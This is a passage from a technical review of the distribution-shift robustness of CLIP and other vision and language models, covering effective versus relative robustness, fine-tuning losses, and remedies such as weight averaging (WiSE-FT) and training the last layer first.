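| CLIP ViT-B/16, filtered web data | 85.0 | 70.6 | 83.4 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 85.1 | 66.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 78.9 | 63.1 |
| ImageNet ResNet-101 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 82.4 | 59.5 |

The ImageNet ViT-B/16 beats the CLIP model of the same architecture by 4.4 points on the hard photographs chosen using CLIP's mistakes. It trails by 2.1 points on those chosen using an ImageNet model's mistakes, even though it does better on the easy ones. The ranking of the second pair of models reverses in the same way.

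Selecting backgrounds by CLIP's mistakes is therefore no fairer than selecting them by ResNet-50's. Either method can reveal a weakness but can't rank the two kinds of model neutrally. A better comparison would choose backgrounds by how rare they are, without looking at any model's predictions.

Most of the reversal comes from the ImageNet models. ResNet-101 lost 13.6 points between easy and hard photographs in the original set and 22.9 in the other set, while most CLIP models' losses differed by less than three points between the two sets. This weakens the claim that CounterAnimal captures features unique to CLIP, because most CLIP models lost about as much on photographs that CLIP had no part in choosing.

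### Whether backgrounds explain the drop on CounterAnimal

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) raises later doubts about the role of backgrounds. It masked groups of similar image patches to find which parts of a photograph a CLIP ViT-B/16 relied on. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Errors that came mainly from the background were almost equally common in the two groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Whether these percentages are shares of all photographs or only of the errors, backgrounds account for less than 1.5 points of the 14.5-point difference. More often, the model relied on the animal but confused it with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

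Removing the background gives a similar result. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024), a CLIP model scored 83.5% on the common group and 68.0% on the rare one on full images. With only the animal visible, it scored 81.6% and 68.4%, so the gap shrank by about 2 points. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also isolated the animals and found that the gap barely changed for some of the strongest CLIP models.

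The hard photographs probably also differ in ways that correlate with the background. For instance, a flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while one in water is standing. CounterAnimal does show that accuracy drops on less typical photographs, but it is a poor measure of how much of that drop comes from backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that includes CounterAnimal, nevertheless repeats the background explanation.

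Backgrounds can matter a lot when they change more drastically. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of scene, such as a living room or a railway track. The same CLIP model lost 23.8 points on average. The loss was almost zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others. The images are synthetic, and editing may also have changed the objects, so the result is weak evidence of how often backgrounds cause mistakes on ordinary photographs.

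### What a high ρ shows when the training data are private

The training data for OpenAI's CLIP models are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the pruning or photographs-only experiments on them. A high ρ is still reasonable evidence that such a model will also do well on new images like those in the test set, if copies of the test images are as rare in its training data as in LAION.

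A high ρ is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of image than about familiar ones. The LAION experiments indicate that a high ρ on renditions most likely comes from training on other renditions. Renditions do not explain a high ρ on photographic shifts such as ObjectNet, but the training data could still include many photographs with similar viewpoints and settings, and no experiment described here has removed them.

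Outsiders can sometimes detect copies of benchmark data in a model's training data without seeing that training data. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) tested four vision-language models on three benchmarks. One test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the benchmark's text in its published order than in shuffled orders, which would suggest that the file was in its training data. Two of the 12 model-benchmark combinations gave a significant result, but the paper attributed one to the way the benchmark groups its questions. Even a reliable version of this test would detect only exposure to the benchmark itself, not to other images of the same kind.

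*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead makes CLIP unlearn certain kinds of image and then tests it on them. This takes less compute than retraining, but a model that has unlearned sketches may keep features it learned from them. Collecting new test images after training ends ensures that the training data contains no copies of them, but the model may still have trained on images of the same kind.

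Only developers can provide the most direct evidence. They could search their training data for near-duplicates of the common test sets, estimate what share of the data is sketches, paintings and other renditions, and publish the results without releasing any images.

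## How fine-tuning changes effective and relative robustness

Zero-shot models like CLIP can have high effective robustness, ρ, but they are often less accurate on a particular task than models trained for it. Developers can fine-tune these models on labeled images for the task, which usually raises standard accuracy. Shifted accuracy may rise or fall, however, and ρ may fall even when shifted accuracy rises.

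### One CLIP model before and after training on ImageNet

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI's CLIP paper, tested a mild form of adaptation by training a new last layer on ImageNet and leaving CLIP's image network unchanged. Standard accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, about three years of progress by the paper's estimate, but average accuracy over seven natural shifts fell slightly. CLIP gained 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 but lost 1.9 on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Its accuracy on the two video sets hardly changed.

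These changes are values of relative robustness, τ, measured from the zero-shot model. Calculating ρ also requires a baseline. For ImageNetV2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the fit

β(x) = expit(0.9225·logit(x) − 0.4896)

The baseline for ordinary models predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 64.2% at CLIP's original ImageNet accuracy and 75.8% at its new one. CLIP scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2 before the adaptation and 75.9% after it, so its ρ fell from 5.9 points to 0.1. An ordinary model that improved as much on ImageNet would have gained 11.6 points on ImageNetV2, twice CLIP's gain.

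On the test sets where CLIP lost accuracy, ρ must have fallen by more than accuracy did. This is because the change in ρ equals τ minus the change in the baseline's prediction, which rises with standard accuracy. On ImageNet-R, for example, accuracy fell by 4.7 points, so ρ fell by more than that, assuming that standard accuracy also rose on the classes in that set.

OpenAI's researchers also varied the amount of ImageNet data, from one image per class up to the full training set. ρ fell as they used more images. With 16 images per class, the adapted model matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate under the shifts. Higher standard accuracy can't explain that loss, so the adaptation itself reduced robustness.

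The CLIP paper left open whether training the whole network would have the same effect. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues tested this on the same CLIP model in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). The table shows the accuracies they reported, with ρ calculated from the fit above and τ measured relative to the zero-shot model. For the last two rows, they averaged the zero-shot weights with the fine-tuned ones, a remedy explained below.

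| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ, ImageNetV2 | τ, ImageNetV2 | Average of five shifts | τ, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | +5.8 | – | 73.4 | – |
| Last layer trained | 85.2 | 75.8 | +0.3 | +5.3 | 72.6 | −0.8 |
| All layers trained | 86.2 | 76.8 | −0.1 | +6.3 | 68.6 | −4.8 |
| Last layer, averaged | 83.7 | 76.3 | +2.8 | +5.8 | 75.9 | +2.5 |
| All layers, averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | +1.8 | +9.0 | 76.9 | +3.5 |

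Training all layers was slightly better than training only the last layer on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but it lowered average accuracy under the shifts by four more points. Accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 77.7% to 65.4%, and on ImageNet-R from 89.0% to 79.8%. A developer who checked only ImageNetV2 would see a gain of 6.3 points and miss these losses.

The values of ρ are less certain for the fine-tuned models than for the zero-shot model. The baseline was fit to models that reach at most 82.9% on ImageNet, so it is an extrapolation above that accuracy.

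### The rise and fall of ρ during training

Andreassen and colleagues at Google measured ρ after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Their main models were BiT networks, a family of large ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, or JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images. They also fine-tuned six older networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.

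On both CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the pretrained networks' effective robustness (ρ) started near zero, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then fell back to about zero. Standard and shifted accuracy were both still rising during that decline, so relative robustness (τ) improved while ρ got worse. Networks that started from random weights never had a substantial ρ. The pattern was the same with different learning rates and loss functions, and whether the team trained all the layers or only the last one.

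The peak was generally higher for larger networks and for those pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. The smallest BiT network was an exception, with its highest peak after pretraining on the smallest dataset. When the team pretrained on random fractions of JFT, the peak grew with the amount of data up to about 32 million images and then leveled off. The team suspects it leveled off because every network had the same number of pretraining steps. An intermediate round of fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the later peak on CIFAR-10.1 by about one point.

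Part of the rise comes from how ρ is defined. A model with no accuracy drop would have a ρ of x − β(x), which is 5.4 points at 20% standard accuracy, 12.8 at 70% and 7.7 at 90%. Even a perfectly robust model's ρ would therefore peak as its standard accuracy rose. When Andreassen and colleagues divided ρ by this maximum, the peak disappeared and the ratio mostly declined throughout fine-tuning.

However, ρ also falls as a share of the maximum possible at each model's standard accuracy, from about 49% for zero-shot CLIP (ρ = 5.8) to only 3% for the model with a newly trained last layer.

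On some test sets, part of a model's effective robustness survives fine-tuning. The BiT network that ended with almost no ρ on ImageNetV2 kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. *Interpreting CLIP* also finds that CLIP models' robustness across five natural shifts decreases after fine-tuning on ImageNet but remains significant.

### What changes in the model's answers

Mania and Sra's theory predicts that a model well above the line must correctly classify many images that more accurate models get wrong. Andreassen and colleagues confirmed this for a BiT network at its peak effective robustness. The network got 237 (10%) of the ImageNet test images that no ordinary model in their collection classified correctly, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The team looked through the 237 images, which came from 198 classes, and found no pattern.

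By the end of fine-tuning, the BiT network overlapped with ordinary models in the images it classified correctly and incorrectly about as much as ordinary models overlap with one another. Fine-tuned CLIP still gave more unusual answers, even though its ρ on ImageNetV2 was close to zero. Unusual answers therefore seem necessary for a high ρ on this kind of shift, but they are not enough.

Retaining accuracy on the pretraining task is not enough to preserve robustness on a different one. Andreassen and colleagues tested whether the decline happens because the network forgets what it learned in pretraining, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 63%, but ρ still disappeared.

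Penalizing the last layer for moving away from its pretrained weights did not keep ρ high at high standard accuracy, and neither did gradually dropping the easiest training images. Training on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised ρ but lowered standard accuracy.

### Satellite images and wildlife photographs

Whether fine-tuned models return to the line depends on the task. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and compared them with networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2 and on satellite images from later years, pretraining raised accuracy both in and out of distribution, but the models stayed on the usual line, so τ was positive and ρ was near zero.

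On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the fine-tuned models followed a different trend line from models trained from scratch. The trend also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a setting that developers normally choose to improve standard accuracy also affected robustness.

Miller and colleagues suggest that viewpoint explains the difference between the tasks. ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which could help a model with images from a camera in a new place. Satellite images are always taken from above, so that variety would be less useful for them. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the photographs also differ in lighting, background and the animals' poses.

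### Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It has three steps.

1. Keep a copy of the zero-shot model's weights, θ₀.
2. Fine-tune the model as usual, starting from those weights, to get θ₁.
3. Average each pair of corresponding weights, using a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

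The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run. An α of 0 gives the zero-shot model and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when there is no better information, and the averaged models in the table above use that value.

With all layers trained, WiSE-FT raised ImageNet accuracy from ordinary fine-tuning's 86.2% to 86.8%, and average accuracy under distribution shift from 68.6% to 76.9%. It improved both effective robustness (ρ) and relative robustness (τ) over ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with the zero-shot model, it improved τ by 3.5 points on average, but its ρ on ImageNetV2 was four points lower. WiSE-FT thus recovers only part of the effective robustness that fine-tuning removes. It keeps some of its gain when the baseline uses two reference test sets.

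Choosing one of the two models at random for each image would give accuracies halfway between theirs, 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under the shifts. The averaged model beats both figures by more than five points, so simply mixing the two models' answers could not produce its results.

When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their scores for each class. The models make different mistakes, and the more confident one usually determines the combined prediction. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident under most of the shifts, so each usually had more influence where it was more accurate.

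It is harder to explain why averaging the weights of all layers works. If two networks start from different random weights, their average usually does no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned network starts from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the whole straight path between them. Wortsman and colleagues connect this to earlier findings about networks that share part of their training, but leave open exactly how the path relates to accuracy under distribution shift.

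The method also helped on shifts outside the main ImageNet group. With α = 0.5, it raised shifted accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife photographs, about 2 on each of the two CIFAR-10 replications, and 9.0 and 23.2 on the two video sets. Standard accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points in these tests, so nearly all of the gain is in ρ. The satellite and wildlife results show that the original model's weights can help even when that model does poorly on the task, since zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on those shifts.

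Averaging also makes the result less sensitive to training settings. For a smaller CLIP model, switching between two learning rates changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy under distribution shift by up to 8 points. A developer who chose between them by ImageNet accuracy could easily pick the less robust model. With WiSE-FT, the developer can adjust α after training, although choosing the best value for a particular shift still requires some data from that shift.

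### Training the last layer first

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traced part of the damage to the start of fine-tuning. Developers often attach a new last layer with random weights and then train all the layers together. The new layer produces poor outputs at first, and training changes the pretrained layers to compensate.

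They analyze a network with two linear layers, f(x) = v·Bx, where B turns the input into features and v is the last layer. If X holds the training inputs, Y the correct answers and L the squared error, the gradient for the features is

∇L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

Each row of this gradient is a combination of training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes how the network handles directions that occur in the training data, but not how it handles other directions. As a result, the part of the feature layer that changed is no longer consistent with the part that didn't.

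Suppose, as an illustration, that the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained feature already equals this sum, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 1. In the training data, x₂ is always zero. If the last layer starts at 0.2 and both layers learn together in very small steps, training ends with a feature of 1.26x₁ + x₂ and a last layer of 0.79. Their product, x₁ + 0.79x₂, is perfect on the training data, but the coefficient of x₂ is 21% too low, which causes errors under the shift, when x₂ is no longer always zero. Training the last layer alone would have raised it to 1 and given the right answer everywhere.

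The remedy that follows from the example is to train only the last layer first, with the pretrained layers frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network from there. The errors are already small when the pretrained layers begin to change, so those layers change less. The table gives average accuracies for six familiar test sets and ten shifted ones.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
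|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Kumar and colleagues report accuracies but not ρ. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the two-stage method has an average τ of +9.6 points, while standard accuracy rises by only 0.6 points. That small rise is very unlikely to explain the gain under shift, so ρ almost certainly improved. Compared with training only the last layer, the two-stage method raises standard accuracy and accuracy under shift by nearly the same amount, so ρ may not have improved.

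Measurements of the networks' features support the explanation. On a set of animal photographs, ordinary fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of shifted images, as the theory predicts. The two-stage method changed both by less than a tenth as much. Also as predicted, ordinary fine-tuning did better than training only the last layer when the pretrained features were of lower quality, and on CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles CIFAR-10.

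Distorted features can't fully explain the decline in ρ, though, because CLIP lost nearly all of its ρ on ImageNetV2 when OpenAI trained only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged. Distortion better explains the extra damage from training all the layers. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, training the last layer lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by 1.6 points, and training every layer lowered it by 12.3.

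Wortsman and colleagues had also started fine-tuning from a good last layer, the one CLIP builds from class names, and still saw these losses. A good starting layer therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and averaging can help further.

### Comparisons from 2026

WiSE-FT is still a standard point of comparison. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives results for a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. The results include FLYP, which fine-tunes with the same contrastive loss used to pretrain CLIP. The last column again uses the baseline from Andreassen and colleagues.

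| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ρ, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.6 | 50.1 | +6.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 65.6 | 36.6 | +0.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 75.1 | 47.6 | +1.2 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 73.0 | 49.6 | 71.4 | 48.1 | +0.9 |

Both methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on every test set. But both are less accurate than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so their τ relative to that model is negative on those sets. With the larger CLIP model, WiSE-FT had a positive τ on both sets. Whether averaging gives the best of both models therefore depends on the model and the shift. None of the four models in the table correctly classified any ImageNet images under adversarial attack, so those with a higher ρ on natural shifts were no more accurate under attack.

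*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favors simpler functions during fine-tuning. For two CLIP models, the penalty raised accuracy on ImageNet and on all five shifted test sets. The paper also combines the penalty with WiSE-FT and plots standard accuracy against average shifted accuracy for the full range of α. The curve with the penalty lies entirely above the one without it. These curves are better evidence than a single pair of scores because they compare the methods at equal standard accuracy, which shows an improvement in ρ without fitting a baseline.

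Other recent work tests whether fine-tuning a model on one task harms its performance on others. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) takes models fine-tuned on ImageNet and evaluates them on other datasets without further training. Measuring ρ and τ on ImageNet's usual shifts would not show that a model had become worse at an unrelated task.

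### Question answering and language models

The CLIP paper asked whether zero-shot language models would show the same pattern. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, using more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about a passage. The reference set was SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia articles, and the 15 shifted sets included news stories, Amazon reviews, medical articles and school textbooks. The team measured performance by F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, instead of accuracy.

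The baseline was fitted to models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, again on the logit scale. Architecture made no difference to robustness among these models, and size made little. Two training methods designed for robustness gave no noticeable gain, and neither did methods that train only a small share of the weights.

Zero-shot models were well above the baseline, as were models that used in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples and the weights stay the same. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but their average scores on the shifted sets were similar. Between these two models, τ is therefore close to zero, while ρ is much higher for the in-context model. Someone who needs answers about many kinds of text would gain little from this higher ρ, because the in-context model is not clearly more accurate on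 such text.

Awadalla and colleagues also found that robustness declined during fine-tuning. For two GPT-type models with more than a billion parameters, the average ρ fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, while performance on SQuAD improved. After fine-tuning, models that kept generating text were more robust than models with a new layer that marked the answer in the passage. The researchers suggest that generating text preserves some of the zero-shot model's robustness.

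The average results did not hold on every dataset. On new Wikipedia articles, each model scored almost the same as on SQuAD, so the models differed little in robustness. On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with web search results, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage.

The comparison also has the same weakness as the comparison of CLIP with ImageNet models, because SQuAD is in-distribution for the fine-tuned models but not for the zero-shot ones. Answer format could add to the effect, since a zero-shot model that words its answers differently from the answer key may lose F1 on every dataset. Lowering both scores in proportion can raise ρ without improving robustness, as it does for a classifier that guesses half its answers. The difference between zero-shot and fine-tuned models is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

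Later research on language models often uses simpler measures. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists performance on out-of-distribution datasets and the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. A model that is better everywhere scores higher on the first, and the second is the raw drop that ρ was designed to replace. Calculating ρ for a current general-purpose model would require a group of ordinary models to define the baseline, and it is not obvious which models count as ordinary when most were trained on huge mixtures of text.

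Weight averaging has carried over to language models more directly. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses WiSE-FT to combine early and late versions of a model fine-tuned on reasoning problems. Early versions give more varied answers, while later ones are more often right on the first try. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, averaging improved results on competition mathematics when the model could make several attempts. These gains in accuracy and variety are not the same as a gain in effective robustness.
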